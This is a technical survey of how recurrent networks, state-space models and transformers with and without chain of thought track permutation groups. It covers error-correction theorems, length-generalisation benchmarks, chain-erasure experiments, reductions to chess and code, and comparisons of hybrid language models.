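These repaired models all use an update that is linear in the state, apart from an added vector, so the theorem of Chung and colleagues applies to them. By that theorem, an update of this kind that tracks a group exactly cannot correct errors in the directions that separate the group's elements.

To determine when the drift is large enough to cause errors, Chung and colleagues define a distinguishability ratio q(t) = R(t)/M(t). At step t, R is the average distance between a hidden state and the mean state for its group element, and M is the smallest distance between the means of two elements. Both distances are calculated from the output layer's inputs. As long as q is below 1/2, a state at the average distance is closer to its own mean than to any other. If M stays constant and R grows by r per step, q reaches 1/2 after about M/(2r) steps. With M = 10 and r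 = 0.05, that is 100 steps, and halving r doubles the number of steps.

They trained networks on Z_2, Z_6 and S_3 with words of up to 60 elements and tested them at lengths from 100 to 1,000. Each cell gives the longest length at which the best one-layer network reached at least 90% accuracy, followed by the same figure for the best two-layer network. A 60 means the network reached that accuracy only at the training length, and a dash means it did not learn the training lengths. The gates in a "token-gated" network depend only on the input, while those in a "state-gated" network also depend on the hidden state. Simple AUSSM is a reduced version of AUSSM, and Negative Mamba is Mamba with negative entries.

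| Network | Z_2 | Z_6 | S_3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | – / 60 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Mamba-3 | 200 / 300 | 100 / 100 | – / 60 |
| AUSSM | 1,000 / – | 200 / 100 | – / – |
| Simple AUSSM | 300 / 400 | 100 / 100 | 60 / 100 |
| Negative Mamba | 1,000 / 1,000 | 100 / 200 | 100 / 200 |
| PD-SSM | 300 / 600 | 400 / 300 | 100 / 60 |
| DeltaProduct | – / – | – / 60 | – / 100 |
| Gated DeltaNet and two close variants | 1,000 / 1,000 | – / 100 | – / 200 |
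| Gated DeltaProduct | 1,000 / 1,000 | 400 / 200 | 400 / 200 |
| Linear recurrent network | – / 100 | – / 60 | – / – |
| Token-gated recurrent network | 1,000 / 700 | 300 / 400 | 500 / 1,000 |
| tanh recurrent network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
| State-gated recurrent network | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |

Only the last two networks, whose response to an input depends on the current state, passed every test. They reached length 1,000 on the three main groups with every random seed, and also reached it on A_4 and Z_2 × Z_4. A transformer trained in the same way got no further than length 60 on Z_2 and Z_6. It did not learn S_3, where it fitted its 10,000 training words but did not generalise to new ones.

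The dashes depend partly on the training procedure. One-layer DeltaProduct failed on S_3 here, but Siems and colleagues had trained a one-layer version that tracked S_3 well beyond 128 elements.

Many linear models reached 1,000 on Z_2, but this is weak evidence that they track the state robustly. The non-identity element of Z_2 can act as h → −h, which flips the sign of an error without changing its size. The error does no harm as long as it is smaller than half the distance between the two states. This margin is smaller for larger cyclic groups. If the k elements of Z_k lie evenly on a circle of radius r, an error larger than r sin(π/k) can cause one to be mistaken for its neighbour. This threshold is r for Z_2, r/2 for Z_6 and about r/20 for Z_60.

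Chung and colleagues also tested the theorem more directly by adding a little random noise to the hidden states of one-layer networks trained on S_3. They added the noise after 20 inputs and compared the later states with those of an undisturbed copy. By step 1,000 the tanh network had reduced the error to about five millionths of its original size. In Negative Mamba about half of the error was left at step 100, but this was not a real correction because the network's diagonal entries shrink the useful differences between states along with the error. In the token-gated network the error had grown by a factor of about 4 × 10^11 at step 500. The network still passed at that length because the distances between its states grew as well.

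The networks failed in two ways, which differed in the ratio q. In Mamba and Mamba-3, q was already above 1/2 when the words exceeded the training length. In Negative Mamba and the token-gated network, q started below 1/2 and rose. Most of the spread in these two networks was at first in directions that do not distinguish the group elements, but near the point of failure most of it was in directions that do. Across 107 runs on S_3, the step at which q crossed 1/2 predicted the longest word length that the network passed, with a correlation of 0.87 on logarithmic scales.

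Not every nonlinear function can correct errors. Chung and colleagues tried several replacements for tanh, and models using ReLU, maxima or minima, or sorting of pairs of numbers all reached length 1,000 on S_3. Two functions that rescale the whole state vector failed, probably because they treat almost all directions alike and so cannot pull the state towards one element's position while leaving the others where they are. Correction can also be built in by hand, as in the model in *A Held-Out Transition-Pair Falsifier for Long-Horizon Non-Abelian State Tracking*, which rounds to the nearest group element.

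Correcting errors usually means giving up the parallel method, but some nonlinear updates can still be combined into one. Applying two maps of the form x → (ax + b)/(cx + d) one after the other gives a third map of the same form. *Kalman Linear Attention* (2026) describes a model with updates of this kind that solves A_5 with one or two layers, whereas linear models needed more layers for longer words. The theorem on linear updates does not cover this model, but its kind of update has a similar limit when the state is a single number. For example, the map x → x/(2 − x) fixes 0 and 1, but it halves small errors near 0 and doubles them near 1. Whenever such a map has two fixed points, its slopes there multiply to 1, so it cannot reduce errors at both.

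### Representing, learning and sustaining a solution

A network may fail because no setting of its weights tracks the group, because training does not find such a setting, or because the trained network drifts. The table separates these causes for S_3, using the theorems on what each model can represent at fixed precision and the lengths that Chung and colleagues measured.

| Network | Can represent S_3 at all lengths | Learned words of up to 60 | Longest length passed |
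|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, two layers | no | no | – |
| Negative Mamba, two layers | no | yes | 200 |
| AUSSM, two layers | yes | no | – |
| Simple AUSSM, two layers | yes | yes | 100 |
| PD-SSM, one layer | yes | yes | 100 |
| tanh network, one layer | yes | yes | 1,000 |

Negative Mamba passed on longer words than two networks that can represent an exact solution. Tracking S_3 requires counting modulo 3 on runs of L's, and Negative Mamba's real diagonal entries make that impossible for long enough words. It still passed at more than three times the training length, so passing at a moderate length does not prove that a network has an exact solution. The theorems do not determine which of these networks passes on the longest words, because that also depends on how small the errors are after training.

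A suitable update does not guarantee that training succeeds. In *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking*, ordinary recurrent networks with one layer and with two failed on Z_60, Z_3 × Z_6 and A_5. Merrill and colleagues had already trained a single recurrent layer that learned both Z_60 and A_5, and LSTMs and GRUs have learned A_5 after first tracking only some of the objects. The failures must therefore come from the training procedure or the size of the network.

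How a task presents its inputs also affects accuracy. IDS4 multiplied words in S_5 perfectly at twice its training length, but in the shell game of Fujii and Yamakita it found the ball only 28% of the time, and always naming the same cup would score 20%. One of its three runs chose the middle cup every time. The other two made mistakes even when no cups moved, so they had trouble remembering where the ball was or pointing to it.

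## What changes when the model writes out its steps

A transformer can write down the running product instead of keeping it in its hidden vectors. Given a word of n elements, it writes s_1, s_2, and so on up to s_n, reading each product back before it writes the next. Researchers call this intermediate text a chain of thought. Writing it removes the limit on depth that applies to a single pass.

### One lookup per token

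To write s_t, the model needs only s_{t−1}, which is the last token it wrote, and g_t, the t-th element of the word. Attention can fetch g_t, and the feedforward part can look up the product s_{t−1}g_t. For the earlier word (23), L, (12), R, (13), L in S_3, the chain is (23), (13), L, e, (13), (12). When the model writes the fifth product, the last token is e and the fifth element is (13), so it looks up e(13) = (13). It can ignore the first four elements because their product is e.

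When the model writes out the running product after each element, each step takes one lookup in the group's multiplication table, which for A_5 has 3,600 entries however long the word is. Each step uses the product written in the previous one, so a four-layer transformer that writes 128 products applies 512 layers in succession. The argument that no fixed-depth transformer can solve A_5 at every length applies only when the number of passes is fixed, and here it grows with the word. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved more generally in 2024 that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the input.

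Writing out the steps takes longer. The doubling method multiplies 128 elements in seven rounds, while the chain takes 128 sequential passes. He and colleagues conjecture that a transformer cannot shorten the chain much, and that accuracy close to 100% on long A_5 words requires a chain whose length grows at least as fast as n / log n, where n is the word length.

### Training transformers to write the products

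In *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style transformers to write running products for Z_60, A_4 × Z_5 and A_5. They compared these models with eight other networks of the same depth and width: an ordinary transformer, a simple recurrent network, an LSTM, S4, Mamba, a looped transformer, a transformer with recurrent connections, and a transformer with pause tokens, which are filler tokens that give a network extra positions to compute in before it answers.

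The transformer with a chain of thought came close to perfect accuracy on whole sequences, even on words with 100 times as many elements as it had layers. The looped, recurrent and pause versions handled longer words than the ordinary transformer, but they also failed as length grew. In theory, pause tokens cannot remove the limit either, because they make a forward pass wider but not deeper.

Zhang and colleagues report that only the transformer with a chain of thought learned all three groups on both ordinary test words and a harder test. On ordinary test words, the LSTM learned all three as well, which is consistent with Merrill and colleagues' finding that a single recurrent layer is enough. The LSTM failed only on the harder test, in which each training word drew its elements from one part of the group, such as the 5-cycles of A_5, while the test words mixed elements from the whole group.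 Zhang and colleagues say that every combination of running product and input still occurred in training.

They suspect that the output format made the difference. The LSTM gave a product after each input but never received its own answers as inputs. Its hidden state for a given product could therefore vary with the kind of elements that produced it, whereas a written product is the same token whatever came before it. The LSTM did not learn the task at all in the chain format. There it has to read the whole word before it writes s_1, so its hidden state must hold every element, which takes about 118 bits for 20 elements of A_5, compared with 6 bits for a running product. A fair comparison would let a recurrent network answer as it reads, as Merrill and colleagues did.

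### Inside a single step

To find where the transformer computes the next product, Zhang and colleagues used activation patching between runs with different answers. Attention heads had little effect, but the first feedforward layer mattered at the position of g_t, as did the last few feedforward layers at the position of s_{t−1}. The final feedforward layer alone accounted for 72% of the rise in the right answer's score.

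For each element of A_5, 60 of the 3,600 pairs of running product and input give that element as the next product. Zhang and colleagues listed the 60 pairs on which each neuron contributed most and checked how well the list matched one of these sets. They assigned 90% of the neurons in the final layer to a product, but by a lenient criterion that required only 12 of the 60 pairs to match, where one would be expected by chance. In the same layer, 15.5% of the neurons matched a set exactly. Prompts also activated almost the same neurons when they led to the same product, and almost entirely different neurons when they led to different products. The last layers thus work much like a multiplication table whose entries are grouped by answer.

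Zhang and colleagues then put errors into the chain. A wrong product anywhere before s_{t−1} had almost no effect on the model's prediction of s_t. When s_{t−1} was wrong, accuracy fell to 1.7%, about the guessing rate, as expected if the model uses the running-product method. After training on chains with such errors, the model reached 89.6% accuracy. It had learned to recover the true product from the hidden vector at the previous position, and it failed again when Zhang and colleagues blocked its access to that position. A model can therefore keep its state in hidden vectors as well as in the written chain.

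In another test, some intermediate products were left out at random during training, and the model learned to work out up to three products ahead in one pass. Later products became readable in later layers. Suppressing the next product also removed the one after it, so the network multiplied in one element at a time, layer by layer, as in the sequential algorithm.

### Longer words than in training

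One might expect a model that has learned the right step to repeat it correctly for words of any length. Zhang and colleagues trained on words of up to 20 elements and tested on longer ones. The table gives the percentage of words answered correctly.

| Length of word | 20 | 21 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer with a chain | 99 | 98.3 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 24 | 8.8 | 0 |

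The claim about words of any length means that a network can learn each length when it trains on that length. Writing out the steps removes the need to compose many elements in one pass, but the model still has to find the right element of the word, g_t, at each step t. Zhang and colleagues saw some attention heads read g_t directly. On longer words, other heads first gathered the whole input at the token that separates the word from the chain of steps, and the model then read g_t from there. A model that learned to summarise 20 elements this way may not be able to include a 25th.

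*Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports similar trouble on S_5. Models were harder to train on S_5 than on parity, their results depended more on the random seed, and they generalised less well to words of length 50. At that length they often fetched the wrong object or the wrong marker of their place in the input. On a related permutation task, the most common first errors were in copying and in updating the state, and a different way of writing the steps greatly reduced both.

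A model can also carry the state forward without writing it as text. In *Latent Reasoning with Supervised Thinking States* (2026), a language model passes learned vectors forward as it reads the input. On sequences longer than those in training, it outperformed a model with a written chain at parity and at tracking several variables. The vectors don't lengthen the context, whereas a written chain grows with every update.

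### What a model can do without its chain

He et al. ask how much of a model's accuracy depends on what it writes. They define a task's ceiling as the best accuracy that constant-depth, polynomial-size threshold circuits can reach on it. For long random words, the ceiling is 100% on Z_60 and A_4 × Z_5 and, if the usual conjecture holds, about 1/60 on both S_5 and A_5. Their three theorems hold for any transformer, however it was trained.

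The necessity theorem applies when someone replaces a model's finished chain of thought with text that does not depend on it, such as filler. Only a fixed number of passes then contributes to the answer, so accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling, and on long A_5 words the model can only guess.

The depth theorem limits how closely a constant-depth procedure can imitate the model's chains. Suppose such a procedure writes the chains and the model uses them to give its final answer. The combined procedure still has constant depth, so its accuracy cannot exceed the ceiling. The distance between the distribution of these chains and that of the model's own, on a scale from 0 to 1, must therefore be at least the model's accuracy minus the ceiling. For a model that is always right on long A_5 words, this distance is at least 59/60.

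The locality theorem concerns the step from the finished chain to the answer. The model takes this step in one pass, so a constant-depth circuit can compute the answer from the word and the chain at least as accurately as the model. All the work that must be done in sequence is therefore finished by the end of the chain.

None of the three theorems requires the chain to be readable, so a model could satisfy them all while writing its running products in a private code.

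He and colleagues tested the predictions on small transformers with two, four or eight layers and words of 8 to 128 elements. Networks that had learned to write out every running product answered every A_5 word correctly at every length. Accuracy was between 1.5% and 1.9% when this chain was replaced by filler, random tokens or a fixed template. For networks without a chain, accuracy collapsed once the words were too long for their depth to handle in a single pass.

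Erasing the chain also reduced the trained networks to guessing on Z_60, where the ceiling is 100% and networks without a chain solved the task. A network that has learned to take its answer from a chain fails without one, even when a single pass would be enough. So a drop in accuracy after erasing does not show that a task needs written steps, and the conclusion that A_5 needs them comes from the theorem.

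He and colleagues also trained four-layer networks to write only every second product, every fourth, and so on. These networks did no better than guessing, and only the full chain worked. Theory does not explain this, because four layers can easily multiply the three elements needed to write every second product. Training more likely failed because the networks no longer had a target for each multiplication. The networks of Zhang and colleagues did learn to skip steps, but they were trained on many chains that kept some neighbouring products.

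The effect of shuffling a chain is harder to interpret than the effect of erasing it. He and colleagues built two models that write identical chains, each ending in many copies of the answer. One model answers with the most common token, and its accuracy stays perfect when the chain is shuffled. The other first checks that the products are in order, and its accuracy drops to chance. The shuffled chain contains the answer in both cases, so a drop in accuracy after shuffling may only reflect how the model reads its chain.

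The same caution applies to the results on mathematics questions. Replacing the chain of thought with filler lowered the scores of four open reasoning models on the MATH-500 benchmark by 52 to 60 percentage points. The highest achievable score on that benchmark is unknown, and some of the drop may come from giving filler in place of a chain to models trained to write one.

### Learning the steps from final answers

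The networks in these experiments saw correct chains during training, but reasoning models also learn through reinforcement learning, which often rewards only a correct final answer. He and colleagues first trained four-layer networks on chains for 32-element words in A_5, stopping before the networks had mastered the task. They then rewarded correct answers using three common reinforcement-learning methods. The networks reached 71% to 80% accuracy with their chains and 1.4% to 1.9% without them. When He and colleagues started from a network that was already perfect, every attempt earned the same reward and the weights did not change.

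Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, studied how a model could find the steps from rewards alone. Their input lists the links of two separate chains of points in random order, followed by a starting point, and the model has to name the last point of the chain containing that starting point. The task is at least as hard as the word problem for S_5. Their reduction starts by drawing a word as a graph in which five paths show where each object goes, so finding an object's final place means following a path to its end.

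The outcome provably depends on the mixture of training examples. If enough examples start close to the end of a chain, a one-layer model learns to follow the chain point by point and can then solve longer examples than it has seen. If such examples are too rare, the model's behaviour barely changes even after a number of updates exponential in the length of the chain. A single correct step earns the reward when the start is next to the end, but when the start is far away, improving one step hardly changes the chance of finishing at the right end, so the reward gives almost no guidance.

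The model could also earn the reward by wandering back and forth until it reached the right end, but training favoured the direct walk. The proof covers a simplified transformer without softmax in its attention, and it assumes the model starts with slight ability. Ran-Milo and colleagues found the same pattern in further experiments that relaxed most of the assumptions. For the word problem, the result suggests mixing short words into the training data when only final answers are rewarded.

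### Open models on permutations in words

General-purpose language models have to apply a rule given in the prompt. He et al. gave their version of the A_5 problem with named orientations to Alibaba's open Qwen3 models and limited the models' reasoning to 2,048 tokens. The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the largest model, which has 32 billion parameters, on 200 words of each length.

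| Group | 4 elements | 6 elements | 8 elements | 16 elements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z_60 | 60 | 32 | 14 | 1 |
| A_4 × Z_5 | 65 | 45 | 24 | 4 |
| A_5 | 62 | 37 | 29 | 4 |

When filler replaced the chain of thought, no model scored above 3% on A_5 at any length. The three groups were about equally hard, although Z_60 needs only addition. The element names hide the addition, so the models apparently worked through the word step by step in every case. The researchers had expected erasing to hurt performance only slightly on the solvable groups, but it hurt more than that.

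They attribute the decline with length to the depth theorem, but the token limit is a likelier cause at these lengths. Lee (2026), in *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models*, measured 230 to 250 tokens of reasoning per permutation in another open Qwen model, with 27 billion parameters. At that rate, the 2,048-token limit allows about eight permutations. Without a tight limit, Lee's model handled much longer sequences in S_5.

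| Permutations in the word | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words right | 96 of 100 | 99 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 23 of 25 | 6 of 8 | 1 of 4 |

A word of 64 or more permutations counts as correct only if every intermediate state is correct. Without written reasoning, the same model solved 3 of 100 words of length 2. It usually gave the second permutation as the answer instead of composing the two.

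Xin (2026), in *Does Chain-of-Thought Reliance Follow a Scaling Law?*, found the same contrast in 25 smaller open models. The task was to track four letters in four boxes through 2 to 24 swaps, which is the word problem for S_4. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 was almost perfect at every length when it wrote out the contents of the boxes after each swap. When models had to answer immediately, the best one solved 58% of the problems with two swaps. With four or more swaps, the capable models averaged 4.1%, the rate expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. Every problem had an even number of swaps, so these models could have scored about 8% by using parity alone, but they did not track it.

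### Current frontier models

Larger models can take a few more steps without writing them out. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, without written reasoning, answered perfectly when a question required two or three successive table lookups and was right more than 75% of the time with four, when the prompt repeated the problem and the tables. Subramani found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra much better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol at such chained questions. Neither test used permutations, but following a chain of lookups resembles tracking one object through a word.

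With reasoning switched on, the strongest models handle very long words. Lee wrote five documents at each of three lengths, in which five people swap rooms 100, 300 or 1,000 times, and asked where everyone ended up. At 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, and Grok 4.7 solved one. Four other models, including the open Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, solved none. In one document everyone ended up where they started, so a model that ignored every swap would have got that one right.

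Sonnet used a median of about 28 reasoning tokens per swap on the longest documents and GPT-6.1 Sol about 16, far fewer than the small Qwen model needed for each permutation. A swap moves only two people, so there is less to write. Lee also asked seven of the models to list only the two people in each swap, and had a program compose the swaps. All seven then solved every document, so any earlier failures came from composing the swaps rather than reading them.

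*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* reports less favourable results on StateBench. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna did well when assignments only overwrote values. On the versions with modular additions or swaps, they fell to chance once the input reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens. Two open models with 7 billion parameters were at chance on the swap version at every length, although one of them has recurrent layers that can in theory track any finite group.

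Lee reran part of the benchmark with 30 problems per setting and a limit of 16,384 output tokens. On inputs of 32,000 tokens with modular additions, Opus 5.5 solved 17 problems and ran out of tokens on the other 13, so its score reflects the token limit. GPT-6 Sol ran out of tokens on only two problems but solved one. With four times the tokens and a higher reasoning setting, it solved four. The same changes raised its score on the swap version from zero to one. When the models could write and run a program, they solved 24 to 30 problems in every setting.

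GPT-6.1 Sol, a close relative of this model, got a perfect score on 1,000 room swaps, which shows that it can keep a running state for a long time. StateBench problems have up to 16 variables, mix swaps with overwritten values and add filler text. A model that gives a wrong answer well short of its token limit may have left out steps it had room to write. The results therefore depend on how much a model writes as well as on whether it can carry out a step.

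### Whether repeating a local rule is composition

If a model writes correct running products for long words it has never seen, it is composing, even though it only repeats a local rule that takes one small lookup per token. A recurrent network that solves A_5 also applies one rule many times. The composing happens in the loop between the model and its text, so the weights need to hold only a single multiplication. Success with a chain is therefore no evidence that the model could compose the same elements in one pass. The difference can be large, as the small models that failed on two permutations without a chain show.

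A correct chain is also weak evidence that a model found the method by itself. Zhang et al. and He et al. trained on complete chains, and Xin's prompts included three worked examples in the required format. Lee's room swaps are a better test because the prompt contained only the document and a request not to run code or use tools.

Changing one of the products a model has written tests whether the model uses them. Xin replaced a state in the middle of a model's own chain with a wrong arrangement and let the model continue. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 models continued correctly from the false state in 97% to 100% of cases, while the smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so in 16% to 18%. Across all 25 models, this rate had a correlation of 0.99 with how accurately a model wrote its own states. Some correlation is inevitable, because a model that cannot apply a swap cannot continue correctly from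 a false state either. But among the more capable models, larger ones continued correctly from the false state more often, even on problems where the model's own steps up to that point had been right.

A model that follows its written steps this closely also carries any mistake into later steps. After a mistake, no model in Xin's experiment returned to the true sequence of states in more than 6% of cases, so a single one usually makes the final answer wrong. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters solved only 42% of the problems with 24 swaps.

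## What the benchmark predicts about language, code and images

Researchers study how neural networks multiply permutations because some useful tasks contain the same problem. Merrill and colleagues give examples from stories, programs and chess. In the story, five people each hold a coin, one coin differs from the others, and pairs of people trade coins. In the program, a line of Python swaps two entries of a list. A sequence of these trades or swaps can express any word in S_5, just as a sequence of ball swaps can. Asking where the odd coin ends up is enough to recover the product, because five such questions, each with the coin starting with a different person, show where every object goes.

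### Turning permutations into chess moves

Chess takes more work because no move exchanges two pieces. In Merrill and colleagues' version of the task, the input is a starting board and a list of moves, each written as the square a piece leaves and the square it reaches. The output is the final board. An illegal move leads to a special null board.

Five black pieces represent the five objects, with a rook on a8 and queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8. All of them can move any distance along a row or column, so the same moves work whichever piece is on a square. Six black moves exchange the pieces on a8 and c8.

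| Black's move | Piece that began on a8 | Piece that began on c8 |
|---|---|---|
| a8 to a7 | a7 | c8 |
| c8 to c6 | a7 | c6 |
| a7 to c7 | c7 | c6 |
| c6 to a6 | c7 | a6 |
| c7 to c8 | c8 | a6 |
| a6 to a8 | c8 | a8 |

White has to move in between, so White steps one piece back and forth between a1 and b1. After six steps the piece is back on a1.

Each permutation in S_5 needs at most four swaps, so it becomes at most 48 moves, counting both sides. A shallow circuit can translate all the elements of a word in parallel using a table with 120 entries. At the end, the rook is on a8 exactly when the word returns the first object to its starting place. A constant-depth circuit that tracked chess boards could therefore solve the word problem for S_5 and, by Barrington's theorem, every problem in NC1. Conversely, a chessboard has finitely many arrangements, so NC1 circuits can track it by combining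 moves in pairs. Together, these results show that chess tracking in this notation is NC1-complete.

The notation matters because "a8 to a7" does not name the piece that moves. Standard notation does, so a model could find the rook from the last move with a rook's letter, without any tracking. Merrill and colleagues note that standard notation may make the task easier. They also ignore the rules for draws. Under the current rules, a game ends once each side has made 75 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which leaves room for only 12 of these swaps.

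### What a reduction proves

The reduction proves that any network that cannot solve S_5 at every length must fail on some sequences of chess moves, so Merrill and colleagues limit their claim to the worst case. The hard sequences shuffle a rook and four queens along the back row for hundreds of moves, which does not happen in real games.

Random words in A_5 are as hard as the worst ones, but this doesn't carry over to real chess games. Randomising a word and translating it into chess gives another artificial shuffle of queens, so a network could track nearly every real game and still fail on all of these shuffles. Ordinary code is similar, because many lines assign a variable a new value. Its earlier history then becomes irrelevant, and a transformer can look up the last assignment. Where swaps do occur, there may be few of them, and a few layers of the doubling method can handle a dozen.

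Solving the word problem for S_5 is not enough to follow a real program, which also requires parsing, handling branches and remembering far more than five objects. The reduction is therefore a reason to look for a connection, but only experiments can show whether there is one.

### Permutations written as code

The experiments closest to the original benchmark keep the permutations but change the format. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, wrote words in S_5 as Python sessions. Each command rearranges five variables, and occasional print statements reveal part of the result. Like language models, the networks learn by predicting the next token, so they get feedback about the state only where the session prints something.

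Siems, Grazzi and colleagues trained a transformer, an ordinary DeltaNet and a DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues, each with 280 million parameters, on 15,000 sessions of 8 to 64 commands. Only the DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues learned the task reliably. It also stayed accurate on sessions of 128 commands with 16 commands between print statements, both twice the largest values in training. One head in its twelfth layer did the tracking. Accuracy fell sharply when they limited that head to non-negative eigenvalues, but the same change to any other head in the layer had no effect.

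So the ranking of architectures on the word problem stays the same when the format changes and the labels are much sparser. But Siems, Grazzi and colleagues point out that some state changes in real code are hidden. A program may swap two variables only if a random number is below one half, or act on the reply of an outside server. A model then has to track the probability of each possible state.

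Linear recurrent networks have trouble with this. If a command swaps the second and third of three variables with probability one half, and a print statement then shows that the second still holds its old value, the third must too. A linear update can set the printed entry to 1, but it cannot rescale the third variable's entry, because the right factor depends on the current state. That entry falls to 1/2, then to 1/4 after a repeat. In 32-bit arithmetic it reaches zero after about 150 repetitions. Siems, Grazzi and colleagues analyse only two natural ways of storing the probabilities, so they do not prove that every linear network fails. The usual word problem cannot detect this weakness because every step is visible.

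The word problem also requires very little memory. The running product of a word in S_5 takes about seven bits to store, while a language model may have to retrieve any phrase from a long document. *Olmo Hybrid* (Merrill, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines state tracking and retrieval in one test. Five variables hold positions in a long list of bits, the code swaps their values many times, and the model must give the bit at the position that one of them now holds. The transformer could retrieve bits but lost track of the swaps. A recurrent network of Gated DeltaNet layers tracked the swaps but forgot parts of long lists. A hybrid with both kinds of layer was almost perfect with up to 128 swaps and 128 bits. Without negative eigenvalues, its accuracy at that size was 57%, where guessing gives 50%.

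### Do better trackers make better language models?

Several groups have trained architectures with better state tracking on ordinary text. Siems and colleagues trained DeltaProduct, with up to three reflections per token, on 35 billion tokens of web text. More reflections improved the average score on standard language benchmarks, but also added parameters. When the researchers compared models of different widths to account for the extra parameters, DeltaProduct still had modestly lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts the next token) than DeltaNet.

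The clearer gain was on long texts, where DeltaProduct with two reflections and 392 million parameters kept its accuracy far beyond its training length of 2,048 tokens much better than a DeltaNet of the same size. Siems and colleagues suggest that this is because extra reflections let the model clear its state faster. Each reflection step can erase one direction of the state, so a state with 128 dimensions takes 128 tokens to clear with one step per token and about 43 with three. If they are right, the extra steps help with long texts for a reason unrelated to permutations.

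Lahoti, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mamba-3*, compared models of about 1.5 billion parameters after training on 100 billion tokens. On average over standard language tests, Mamba-3 scored 0.6 percentage points above Gated DeltaNet. A variant that does more computation per token, with other layers shrunk to keep the parameter count the same, scored 1.8 points above Gated DeltaNet and 2.2 above a transformer. Mamba-3 differs from Mamba-2 in several ways at once, so we can't tell how much of the gains comes from better state tracking. Lahoti and colleagues also aim mainly for the solvable kind of tracking, such as parity. In the tests of Fujii and Yamakita, Gated DeltaNet with the wider range of β did far better on S_5 than Mamba-3 without a reflection. Mamba-3 did better on language, though the two studies may have used different versions of Gated DeltaNet.

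Lahoti and colleagues describe how the transition matrices of state-space models became simpler from S4 to Mamba to Mamba-2. This mostly did not hurt language modelling, but restricting the eigenvalues to real, non-negative values made the models worse at simple state tracking.

The largest controlled comparison is between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3, an open transformer from the Allen Institute for AI. Merrill, Li and colleagues built the hybrid by replacing three of every four layers in Olmo 3 with Gated DeltaNet layers that allow negative eigenvalues. The hybrid has 7.0 billion parameters and the transformer 6.8 billion, and both trained on about six trillion tokens. The hybrid reached the transformer's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, after training on 49% fewer tokens.

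The table gives their scores after this training and after mid-training, a shorter stage on selected data. LBPP is a set of programming problems, and BBH is a set of reasoning tasks.

| Test | Olmo 3, first stage | Hybrid, first stage | Olmo 3, mid-training | Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| MMLU Pro | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
| BBH | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
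| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| LBPP | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |

The first-stage scores are the fairer comparison, because the hybrid's mid-training used a larger batch size and a data mixture from a bigger Olmo 3 model. If tracking swapped variables were the main source of the hybrid's advantage, code should benefit most, but code was the area where the hybrid did worst. BBH is the closest of these tests to entity tracking because a few of its tasks involve working out who holds which object after a series of swaps, but its score is an average over many unrelated tasks.

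### Removing only the ability to track

Merrill, Li and colleagues also trained smaller models, from 60 million to about one billion parameters, on identical data, and fitted the loss with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. With both exponents fixed at 0.22, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% confidence intervals did not overlap. If the other terms were equal, the hybrid would reach the same loss with about (94.9/83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.8 times fewer tokens.

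In theory, an ability that few sentences need might improve learning in general. Suppose predicting text requires many separate skills, some common and some rare, and an architecture can represent only a fraction of them with a compact rule. For the rest, the network has to store a larger table that covers the common cases, which takes more parameters or more examples. An architecture that can represent more skills this way would then have a lower loss at every size, even if nobody can identify the sentences responsible.

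One can test this explanation by comparing two hybrids that differ only in whether they allow negative eigenvalues. On code-like swap tasks with 128 updates, the hybrid with negative eigenvalues was nearly perfect, while the one without them was right 36% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. On ordinary text, the two had very similar scaling curves. Merrill, Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may contradict their theory, though they leave open whether Gated DeltaNet can solve some NC1-complete problems without negative eigenvalues.

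Other comparisons in the same study fit the theory better. At the one-billion scale, the average loss on a set of mathematics, code and reasoning questions was 0.698 bits per byte for a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers, 0.682 for the transformer and 0.669 for the hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers. But Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet differ in more than the groups they can track. The models also had different numbers of parameters, although they had the same number of layers and the same width. Removing negative eigenvalues is the cleaner test, and doing so had almost no effect on language.

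### Rotating objects in images

Lyu, Liu and Yan (2026), in *On the Intrinsic Limits of Transformer Image Embeddings in Non-Solvable Spatial Reasoning*, apply the same theory to vision. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, its embedding. They ask whether each rotation g has a single matrix ρ(g) such that the embedding of a rotated object always equals ρ(g) times the embedding of the original. They argue that an encoder of fixed depth cannot have this property unless TC0 equals NC1, because the rotations in three dimensions include a copy of A_5.

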